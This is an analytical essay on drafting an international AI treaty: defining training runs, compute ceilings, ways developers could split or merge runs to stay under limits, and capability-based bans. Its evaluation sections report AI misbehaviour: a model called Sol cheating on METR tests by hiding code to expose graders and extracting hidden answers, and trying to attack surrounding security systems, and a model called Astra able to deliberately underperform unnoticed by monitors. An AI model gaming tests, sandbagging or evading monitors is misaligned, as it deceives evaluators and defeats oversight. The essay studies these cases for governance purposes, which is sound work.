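Developers save copies of a model during training so that they can restart after a fault. A developer could therefore stop at 9 × 10²³ FLOP, close the project, and continue a month later for another 9 × 10²³. The MIRI draft would still prohibit the second stage. If the two stages count as one run, the total of 1.8 × 10²⁴ is over the main limit. If they count separately, the second is post-training and is nine times the limit for that.

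Repeated post-training is a more serious gap. A developer could post-train the same model twenty times, using 9 × 10²² FLOP each time. Each run would be lawful, but together they would use 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the draft allows for training a new model from scratch.

Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging the parameters of several versions that share an ancestor. Suppose that the ancestor took 6 × 10²³ FLOP and that eight teams each give their copy another 8 × 10²². Each version is within the limits. The merged model contains the results of

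6 × 10²³ + (8 × 8 × 10²²) = 1.24 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is over the main limit. Averaging a trillion parameters takes only about 10¹³ operations, and it may not count as training at all, since a plain average does not optimise anything.

One counting rule would cover all these cases. The treaty could give each model a running total, equal to the computation in its latest run plus the total of every model it was built from, with shared ancestors counted once. Models older than the agreement would start from zero on the day it took effect. The rule would sometimes overstate a model's strength, since eight merged versions are probably not as good as one run of the same total size. It would also require records that follow a model from one owner to the next, which is difficult for open-weight models. The treaty could copy START and assign a high figure to any model whose owner cannot document its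 history.

Training on another model's outputs is harder to fit in. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment), and running a model takes about 2. If a model with 10¹¹ parameters writes 10¹² tokens, and a developer uses them to train a new model with 10¹⁰ parameters, the costs are

Writing the text: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP

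Training the new model: 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

Read literally, the MIRI draft counts only the second figure, although the first is more than three times as large. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts and training rewards the good ones, so the computation used to generate text is part of training and arguably does count. A developer could therefore reduce its total by generating all the text before training begins. The treaty could close that gap by counting any computation used to produce training data. Counting the older model's own training as well would go too far, because so much text on the internet now comes from AI models that almost every new model would inherit a share of another developer's total.

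A model that keeps learning while people use it has no final training run to measure. If a service uses 10²¹ FLOP a day to update its model, it passes the draft's post-training limit after 100 days, but only if those days count as one run. The draft also requires developers to report all their training data before starting a run above 10²² FLOP. This service would reach that figure in ten days, and its developer could not report the data in advance because it would come from conversations that had not yet happened. A treaty could instead approve such training for a fixed period and add the compute from each period to the model's total. Developers would then have a reason to let the model keep written notes on what it learns, since this leaves the parameters unchanged and so isn't training.

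### Why a training run is harder to define than an explosion

The nuclear part of an explosion lasts about a millionth of a second, so other states may detect it but cannot interrupt it. A large training run sends out no signal of its own, since from outside the data centre uses electricity and gives off heat much as it would for other heavy computing. But the run lasts weeks or months, which is long enough for inspectors to stop it before it crosses the limit. Germany and Sweden wanted to create a similar chance to act early when they proposed banning preparations for nuclear tests.

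Leaving the banned event undefined would also be more dangerous in an AI agreement than it is in the CTBT. The CTBT does not define "nuclear explosion," but nobody disputes that a 20-kiloton blast is one. The arguments are only about the smallest experiments, which may have little military value. Leaving "training run" undefined would cause arguments about the strongest models, because developers build those in many linked stages, with repeated post-training and training on text generated by earlier models.

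## Setting a ceiling on training compute

Once a treaty has defined a training run, it has to set a maximum size for one. Most proposals measure size in FLOP, and the European Union and California already use FLOP thresholds in their laws. The figure is fairly easy to calculate, and developers know it in advance. However, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model every year, so a state that wants the limit to last may have to give up more than large training runs.

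### How developers estimate training FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two common methods for estimating training compute. Developers can calculate it from their chips' running time and the speed they achieve, or use the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token.

One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens:

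6 × (6 × 10⁸) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

Another has a billion parameters, and its developer reported 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100. Assuming that the chips achieved half their peak speed:

370,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

A third model on the list has 3.8 billion parameters but took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, because its developer used far less data. A limit on FLOP is therefore not the same as a limit on model size.

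The rule of thumb assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, but many large models have a "mixture of experts" design and use only some of them for each. Suppose a model has 10¹² parameters, uses 5 × 10¹⁰ for each token and trains on 10¹³ tokens. Its developer would count 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but an inspector who knew only the total number of parameters would calculate 6 × 10²⁵, which is twenty times too high. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such designs raise the question of which compute should count. A treaty should answer that question explicitly.

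The EU also expects developers to count the compute they use to generate private training data, including data they throw away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. When a developer merges several models, the compute used to train each of them counts too. These rules would close the MIRI draft's gaps on merged models and on text generated before training. The EU doesn't require developers to count compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, or training a larger model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one.

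The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. That margin is reasonable for a law that imposes paperwork, but it could undermine a ban. A developer that reports 8 × 10²³ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁴, which is over the MIRI draft's ceiling. A treaty could require the upper end of the estimate to stay below the limit.

### Why drafters chose compute

A developer can calculate how many FLOP a training run will use before it starts, so a ministry can approve or refuse it in advance. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they write that nobody can confidently predict this before training. The Commission likewise found it infeasible to list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also treated compute as second best. They thought an ideal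 agreement might require developers to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but that the field understood too little about AI safety to base an agreement on one.

Compute also correlates with capability. Researchers have observed scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as developers add parameters and data. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews suggested alternatives to compute. The number of parameters tracks compute but is harder to monitor, and there is no standard way to measure data quality. Another advantage of compute is that it depends on chips, which come from a few suppliers and which governments can count or withhold.

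### Bans at 10²⁴ FLOP and duties at 10²⁵

Besides banning large training and post-training runs, the MIRI draft requires monitoring of training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before such a run, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission. The draft's technical body may grant exceptions to the ban above 10²⁴ FLOP for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

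Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They believed that models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP were not dangerous with the methods of the time, and they wanted a margin in case methods improved. By their count, 50 to 100 existing models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are open-weight models that a treaty could not take out of use, so the draft limits post-training separately.

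The domestic thresholds are higher and have milder consequences.

| Training compute | Rule | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI draft | The developer needs approval and accepts monitoring |
| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI draft, for post-training | Ban |
| 10²³ FLOP | EU guidelines, for models that generate language, images or video | The model normally counts as general-purpose, and its developer must document it |
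| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft | Ban |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | The EU presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must test the model, secure it and report serious incidents |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents |

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, uses a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same figure for its reporting requirements, but the US government has since revoked the order.

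A developer can contest the EU's presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. Under EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third is 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times what the MIRI draft would allow for a modification.

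Most treaty proposals would start regulating at a lower threshold than these laws. Scholefield and colleagues found initial thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models.

A treaty has good reason to use a lower figure. A domestic regulator that notices a model late can still make its developer test and secure it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that rival states may never be able to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a dangerous model, even when the developer has done so. The harm from setting a treaty's threshold too high may therefore be permanent.

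### What sixteen chips can do

The MIRI draft requires states to place any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. The drafters chose this size to fit the FLOP limits. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second when it works with 8-bit numbers, so at half that speed 16 of them perform

16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second

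10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63.2 million seconds, or two years

The owner of an unmonitored cluster could reach the monitored tier of training compute in about a week, but would have to run the cluster continuously for two years to reach the banned level.

The same chips would take about twice as long with 16-bit numbers. The MIRI draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers therefore finishes sooner, but its FLOP total stays the same. Operations on 32-bit numbers presumably count as more than one each. The EU counts every operation equally, whatever the format.

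### How fast the ceiling ages

These calculations assume the training methods of 2025. If the compute needed for a given capability falls *r*-fold every year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² after

*t* = ln 100 ÷ ln *r* years

The last column shows how long 16 H100s would need, a year from now, to train a model that takes them two years today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10²⁴ becomes 10²² | Time on 16 H100s after one year |
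|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 244 days |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 122 days |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 46 days |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 12 days |

The same periods apply to larger amounts of training compute, where they matter more. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fit under the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling after 4.2 years at the slowest of these rates and after little more than a year at the fastest.

The 3-fold rate comes from work by Ho and colleagues in 2024, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a scaling law that relates a model's prediction error *L* to its parameters *N* and training data *D*:

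*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

*E* is the error that remains however large the model is, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then let each parameter and each token count for more every year, and estimated how quickly that value had grown. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives their result more exactly as 2.83-fold a year, so the compute needed halves every eight months. The estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and is based on how well models predict text after pre-training. It leaves out post-training, which developers have since relied on much more.

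The two fastest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level on an index of test scores, the paper measures how quickly the least compute used to reach that level fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median across the levels was 16-fold a year, and an average using the author's own weights was about 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2-fold and 200-fold. At those extremes, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in 6.6 years or in about ten months.

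"Catch-up" here means matching an earlier model, which is probably easier than going beyond every existing model. One participant in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought a 16- to 26-fold fall in the cost of reaching a given test score was plausible but overstated the underlying progress. The catch-up rate suits a treaty meant to stop more states from matching today's best models, but it is probably too high for one meant to prevent models stronger than any that exist.

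The 6-fold rate is a middle case. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly fall at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, but notes that different assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common capability scale and estimates that, with the same training compute, they improve by 0.1 to 1.6 points a year, with a median of about 0.4.

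All these rates describe a world with no ceiling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes, the switch to the transformer design and a better balance between model size and data. Both helped large runs more than small ones, so a ceiling on compute might slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. But this evidence is partly extrapolated and is about pre-training, so a drafter would be unwise to depend on it. Even at the 3-fold rate, the margin that Scher and colleagues built into their ceiling would not last long.

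### Why the draft also restricts research

If a treaty lowered the ceiling every year to offset algorithmic progress, Scher and colleagues point out, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink at the same rate, until inspectors had to monitor home computers. They doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed 7.2-fold at once, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Barnett concludes that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

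The MIRI draft restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose models. It also restricts research on training spread across many small sites, on AI chip manufacturing and on more efficient chip designs. An international body would classify each restricted topic as either controlled, so that researchers could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain lawful if it did not advance general capabilities.

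The research limits add a great deal to what a state gives up. A ceiling alone affects the few organisations that can afford very large runs. The research limits would affect thousands or tens of thousands of people, by the drafters' estimate, and foreign officials could interview them and track where they work. A state would also give up better AI chips, even those it wanted only to run models it already had. The NPT has no such rule, and under Foster's criteria even research on plutonium metal can be lawful.

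The limits on research are also less clear than the compute ceiling they protect. A laboratory can add up the FLOP of a planned training run, but often cannot know whether an experiment will "significantly increase model capabilities" before running it. Epoch AI thinks most recent progress may come from better data instead of new algorithms. If so, an effective ban would have to cover people who clean, select and write training text, whose work looks much like ordinary publishing or software work. Barnett adds that limits on human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

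The United States has restricted ideas before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. But the government controlled most nuclear work at the time, whereas AI researchers have published their methods for years.

### Whether compute can support a ban

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were short-sighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and inconsistent. Developments since then have mostly strengthened her case. OpenAI reportedly used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier, so a ceiling between the two would have banned GPT-4.5 while allowing GPT-5, the more capable model.

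In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) describes four ways to build a very capable model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use more compute at inference, for example by having the model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses a lot of compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, but 10²⁴ FLOP is also the MIRI draft's training limit. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that developers often need very little extra training to teach a model to use inference this way, so the draft's separate limit on post-training may not prevent it.

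Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of inference might need so many chips that they would only be possible in data centres already under monitoring. This is more convincing for some uses than for others. A model with 10¹¹ parameters takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write one token. If it makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and writes a million tokens each time, it uses

(2 × 10¹¹) × 1,000 × 10⁶ = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

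Sixteen H100s could do this in about three and a half hours if they ran as efficiently as in the training example, which is optimistic. An unmonitored cluster could therefore run a great deal of inference on a single hard problem, but not on thousands of problems a day.

A ceiling on training compute can ban harmless specialised models and permit dangerous ones. The Commission does not count a weather-forecasting model as general-purpose even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the MIRI draft would ban one trained with slightly more unless its developer obtained an exception. A much smaller model trained on biological data might be more dangerous. President Biden's executive order therefore set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a treaty could do the same.

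Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute as an "initial filter" to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and should revise the threshold often. Two years later, Ansari still considered thresholds a useful first screen but insufficient on their own.

This is a good defence of the EU's threshold, because a developer that exceeds it faces further tests and can argue that its model is harmless. It is a much weaker defence of a ban. The MIRI draft uses compute as a first filter only between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where inspectors examine each run. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it bans runs based on compute alone, apart from the exceptions. The case for that ban has to rest on caution, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs and states may be unable to undo a mistake. A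 government that believes the danger is extreme may accept that argument even though the ceiling would forbid many harmless models.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that uses a compute threshold only to determine which developers must submit to audits of their models and security. A network of public AI safety institutes could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. States would give up much less under this arrangement, but whether a model was lawful would depend on how well auditors could judge what it can do.

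## Defining the object by what a model can do

A treaty could ban a dangerous ability instead of capping training compute. Such a ban would cover small dangerous models, and it would not weaken each time someone found a way to train with less compute. But while an inspector can calculate compute by adding up FLOP, they have to run experiments to find out what a model can do, and in 2026 one such experiment on a single model gave results that differed more than twentyfold.

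*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article about rules for new technologies, shows why drafters want to name the danger directly instead of using a stand-in for it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade states to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so they were never legally in orbit. The article also explains why drafters still use stand-ins. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is easier to obey and enforce than an order to drive safely, even though some fast driving is safe and some slow driving is not. A capability ban is closer to the order to drive safely.

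### Three ways to write a capability ban

A drafter could name a particular ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, does this at two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer one without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. These descriptions are close to the danger itself, but somebody still has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help, and a list of abilities covers only the dangers its drafters thought of.

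Alternatively, the treaty could cap a model's score on a general index. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one option, that companies doing AI research use only models below a set score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Such a cap might cover dangers nobody had listed, but it could miss a specialised biological model that is poor at everything else. The meaning of a fixed score may also change over time. The project considers a rule based on age simpler, such as allowing companies to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

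In principle, the project would prefer to limit risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below 1% a month. A definition relies more on judgement the more directly it measures the danger, and the project concedes that these estimates are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them.

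A treaty could also forbid a level of overall ability, as the MIRI draft does with superintelligence.

### The MIRI draft's definition of superintelligence

Parties promise in Article I not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence "by any means". Scher and colleagues define superintelligence in Article II as an AI whose "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" would let it "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

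No experiment could confirm that a model meets this definition without causing the disaster the treaty is meant to prevent. Examiners could test related skills, such as designing a pathogen or escaping from a monitored computer, but they would be applying their own definition. Whether a model qualifies also depends on the world around it, since better vaccines and network defences might take it out of the category. The paper's introduction uses a different definition, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A model that was superhuman only at virology might meet the first definition but not the one in the introduction.

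Scher and colleagues supplement the definition with a ban, in Article I, on activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it. They also want to keep anyone from building superintelligence by accident, and they contrast their approach with the international protocol on blinding lasers, which bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. That wording depends on the designer's purpose, so it does not stop anyone from making such a laser by accident.

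### Presuming the purpose instead of proving it

Under the second part of the draft's definition, AI development that breaks the training limits without explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

Foster's criteria for the NPT require evidence of what a nuclear activity is for. Under the MIRI draft, an accuser has to show only that a run exceeded the limit and that the treaty's technical body had not authorised it, and those two facts establish the purpose. In 1974 India defended its nuclear explosion as peaceful, but under the draft a state that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP without authorisation could not defend itself by saying that it only wanted a better translation service.

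The presumption also makes the breach more serious, because the treaty treats exceeding a numerical limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, when it might otherwise look like a technical offence. This gives the other parties grounds for their strongest responses. In the draft, responses begin with diplomacy and sanctions and can extend to disrupting the project.

This could have serious consequences for a state that exceeds the limit by mistake. Suppose inspectors approve a medical-imaging model at an estimated 9 × 10²³ FLOP, but the run uses 30% more. At 1.17 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the run is over the limit and arguably outside the approval. The state must halt the run and report it, and the technical body may let it resume. But the presumption has no exception for mistakes and no procedure for rebutting it, so an official who discovers the error has a reason to keep quiet.

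Some countries' drug laws presume that a person carrying more than a certain amount intends to sell it, but let the accused prove otherwise. An AI treaty could likewise let a state rebut a presumption about a training run if it reported the run promptly and opened its code, data and weights to inspectors. This would work best for narrow models, whose training data show what they are for. An explanation from the owner of a general language model would prove little, because such a model can serve almost any purpose.

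### Discovering the breach after training

Scher and colleagues admit that they settled for compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They also argue that governments must halt training before anyone produces a dangerous system, because governments would then have to control inference as well, which would require more invasive measures. A ban based only on capability would take effect after the weights existed and somebody could copy them.

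On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. The company tightened its security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Even with complete access to the model, the company did not reach a firm conclusion until 1 September, 25 days later. Under a treaty that banned Critical models, the United States would have been in breach for at least that long without knowing it.

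A state could avoid learning that it had breached a capability ban by never testing its models, so the ban needs to require testing, including during training. The MIRI draft has something like this for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Its technical body can ask for saved copies of the unfinished model and can pause a run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". A drafter could make this more definite by setting a warning level some way below the forbidden one and requiring the run to stop there. If examiners tested the model after every 10²³ FLOP, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could go at most a tenth of its length past the warning level before they noticed.

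### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

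When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
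|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The longest figure in the table, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time work. A treaty that banned models with a horizon above 48 hours would allow Sol under METR's usual rule and ban it under either of the other two. METR considered none of the three results robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but it based this judgment partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

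METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring whether a model can do the task as set. It may be the wrong rule for a treaty about hacking, because a model that breaks into the system marking its work has shown some hacking ability. Counting each cheat as a success is no better, since that credits Sol with long programming tasks it never did. A treaty would have to score hacking separately from the ability to do the assigned task. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so even with separate scores, two laboratories could apply the same rule and disagree.

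### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, scores models partly by how many actions they need compared with people. To play, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the game and passes on its moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

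A spending limit would not have closed the gap, because the higher-scoring runs cost less. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. With the Standard harness at medium reasoning effort, Astra scored 38.6% and the run cost about $48,000.

The same thing had happened with Sol in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported an increase from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, still a very large increase.

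ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools. A ban should probably use the second kind of test, since anyone who wants to misuse a model will use the best tools available. But a lawful model could then become unlawful without any change to its weights, because a programmer in another country had written a better harness.

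### What the treaty would have to fix

Choosing tasks is difficult because models may have seen published ones in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that the result was contaminated and built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. A treaty would similarly need new tasks that are kept secret. The most realistic hacking tasks involve real systems, but neither the United States nor China would willingly give a joint body a list of weaknesses in its own systems. Testing models on commercial software that both countries use might be an acceptable compromise.

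The treaty must also fix the tools and the number of attempts. If a model succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An examiner who allows one attempt will almost certainly pass a model that an attacker with a moderate budget could use successfully.

The examiner needs more independence than outside testers have now. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

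A state might also train a model to underperform on these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without them noticing. AI Futures Project thinks examiners could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and reviewing the developer's research for signs that the model was trained to underperform. Both methods require access to the weights or to internal records, which is much more access than an ordinary user account provides.

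### How OpenAI applied its own line

Developers have nevertheless applied capability lines. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find flaws of every severity, unknown to the makers, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

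In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra met this threshold. In expert-led assessments, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It had also used several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI applied the threshold even though this meant delaying parts of Astra's development and release and restricting access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

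Someone who read "many" critical systems strictly could still have concluded that Astra fell short of the Critical threshold. Irregular, an outside evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's average success rate on one set of cyber tests was 59%, against 27% for Sol. But most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges on real systems remained unsolved, and Astra solved none in the top category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, had called the Critical threshold "extremely high" and the High one vague. Astra reached the Critical threshold less than seventeen months after OpenAI published the two.

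OpenAI also judged its own model. Under the framework, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the policy does not commit the company to any particular practice for reducing risk. OpenAI still released Astra, with added safeguards, two days after the finding. Under a treaty, the same finding would make the model illegal, so a company would have far more reason to read "many" strictly.

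### A sample clause and two models

The clause below bans one named ability. Its numbers are only illustrative.

1. No Party shall develop, possess or operate an AI model that, without human help after the first instruction, can find previously unknown flaws in at least two of ten test systems and use them to take control of those systems.
2. The Examiner shall secretly choose the ten systems from fully updated commercial products, and shall choose new ones for each test.
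3. The Examiner shall test the model without its safeguards, with the most effective tools known to the Examiner or the developer, and shall allow 100 attempts on each system.
4. A Party shall submit a model for testing after every 10²³ FLOP of training, and shall stop training if the model takes control of one system.
5. A model that a Party should have submitted but did not shall be presumed to be prohibited until the Examiner has tested it.

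GPT-5.6 Sol would probably be lawful, because OpenAI rated it High, not Critical. However, nobody has published results for this exact test. The tricks Sol used against METR would not count, because METR's marking software is not one of the ten systems.

Astra would probably be unlawful, but its developer could contest that finding. The attack through the browser seems to count. The attack on the operating system began from an ordinary user's account. The clause does not specify whether a model may start with one, and a second draft should. OpenAI's description also leaves unclear how much the experts helped during the assessments, but the Examiner's own test would settle that.

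The clause would allow Sol, which behaved worse than Astra in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that having no failures in such tests does not prove a model is reliable. Banning the ability still makes sense however the model behaves, because someone who stole Astra's weights could retrain it to attack. But the ban would also remove a useful defensive tool. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers.

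The fourth paragraph reintroduces compute as the rule for choosing which models to examine, because an examiner cannot test them all. A model trained with 9 × 10²² FLOP would still be illegal under the first paragraph if it could take control of two systems, but its developer would not have to submit it for examination.

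## Closing other routes: acquiring frontier AI without training it

A ban on building dangerous models does not stop a state from getting one that somebody else built. The NPT's drafters faced the same gap with bombs and closed most of it by adding "otherwise acquire" and "control" to the ban on manufacture. Both ideas apply to AI, but they fit less well because a state can copy, rent or imitate a model.

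### What "otherwise acquire" and "control" add

The TPNW, the 2017 ban treaty, also uses the words "otherwise acquire", which the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor reads as covering every way of getting a weapon except producing it. Its examples are importing, leasing or borrowing a weapon and, in theory, recovering a lost one or capturing or stealing one. On that reading, a state would breach the treaty whether it bought a weapon, accepted one as a gift or seized one in battle.

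Articles I and II of the NPT forbid nuclear-weapon states to transfer control of a nuclear weapon, and other states to receive it, "directly, or indirectly". Because the ban includes control, it applies even when another state still owns the weapon. The rule was awkward from the start because American bombs were already in Europe.

The United States has shared nuclear weapons with its NATO allies since 1954 and now keeps some in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. It has custody of them in peacetime, but allied crews train to use them and, under NATO policy, could receive authority to do so in a war. Russia says it began delivering warheads to Belarus in 2023 under a similar arrangement.

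Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, finds that the treaty's text can be read either way on whether Belgium has acquired a nuclear weapon. To "transfer" something can mean to move it from one place to another, as the United States does when it brings a bomb to Belgium. It can also mean to hand over possession or control, which the United States does not do while it keeps custody. "Control" is also ambiguous, since an ally that helps plan NATO's nuclear policy has some influence over the weapons but cannot decide alone to use them.

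During the negotiations, the British delegate said that proliferation occurs when a state gains an "independent capability to fire nuclear weapons", meaning that it could fire them without a nuclear-weapon state's agreement at the time. The Soviet Union opposed joint ownership and any access for allied soldiers, but its proposals did not rule out stationing nuclear weapons abroad under a nuclear-weapon state's command. India and other non-aligned states wanted no exceptions for members of alliances.

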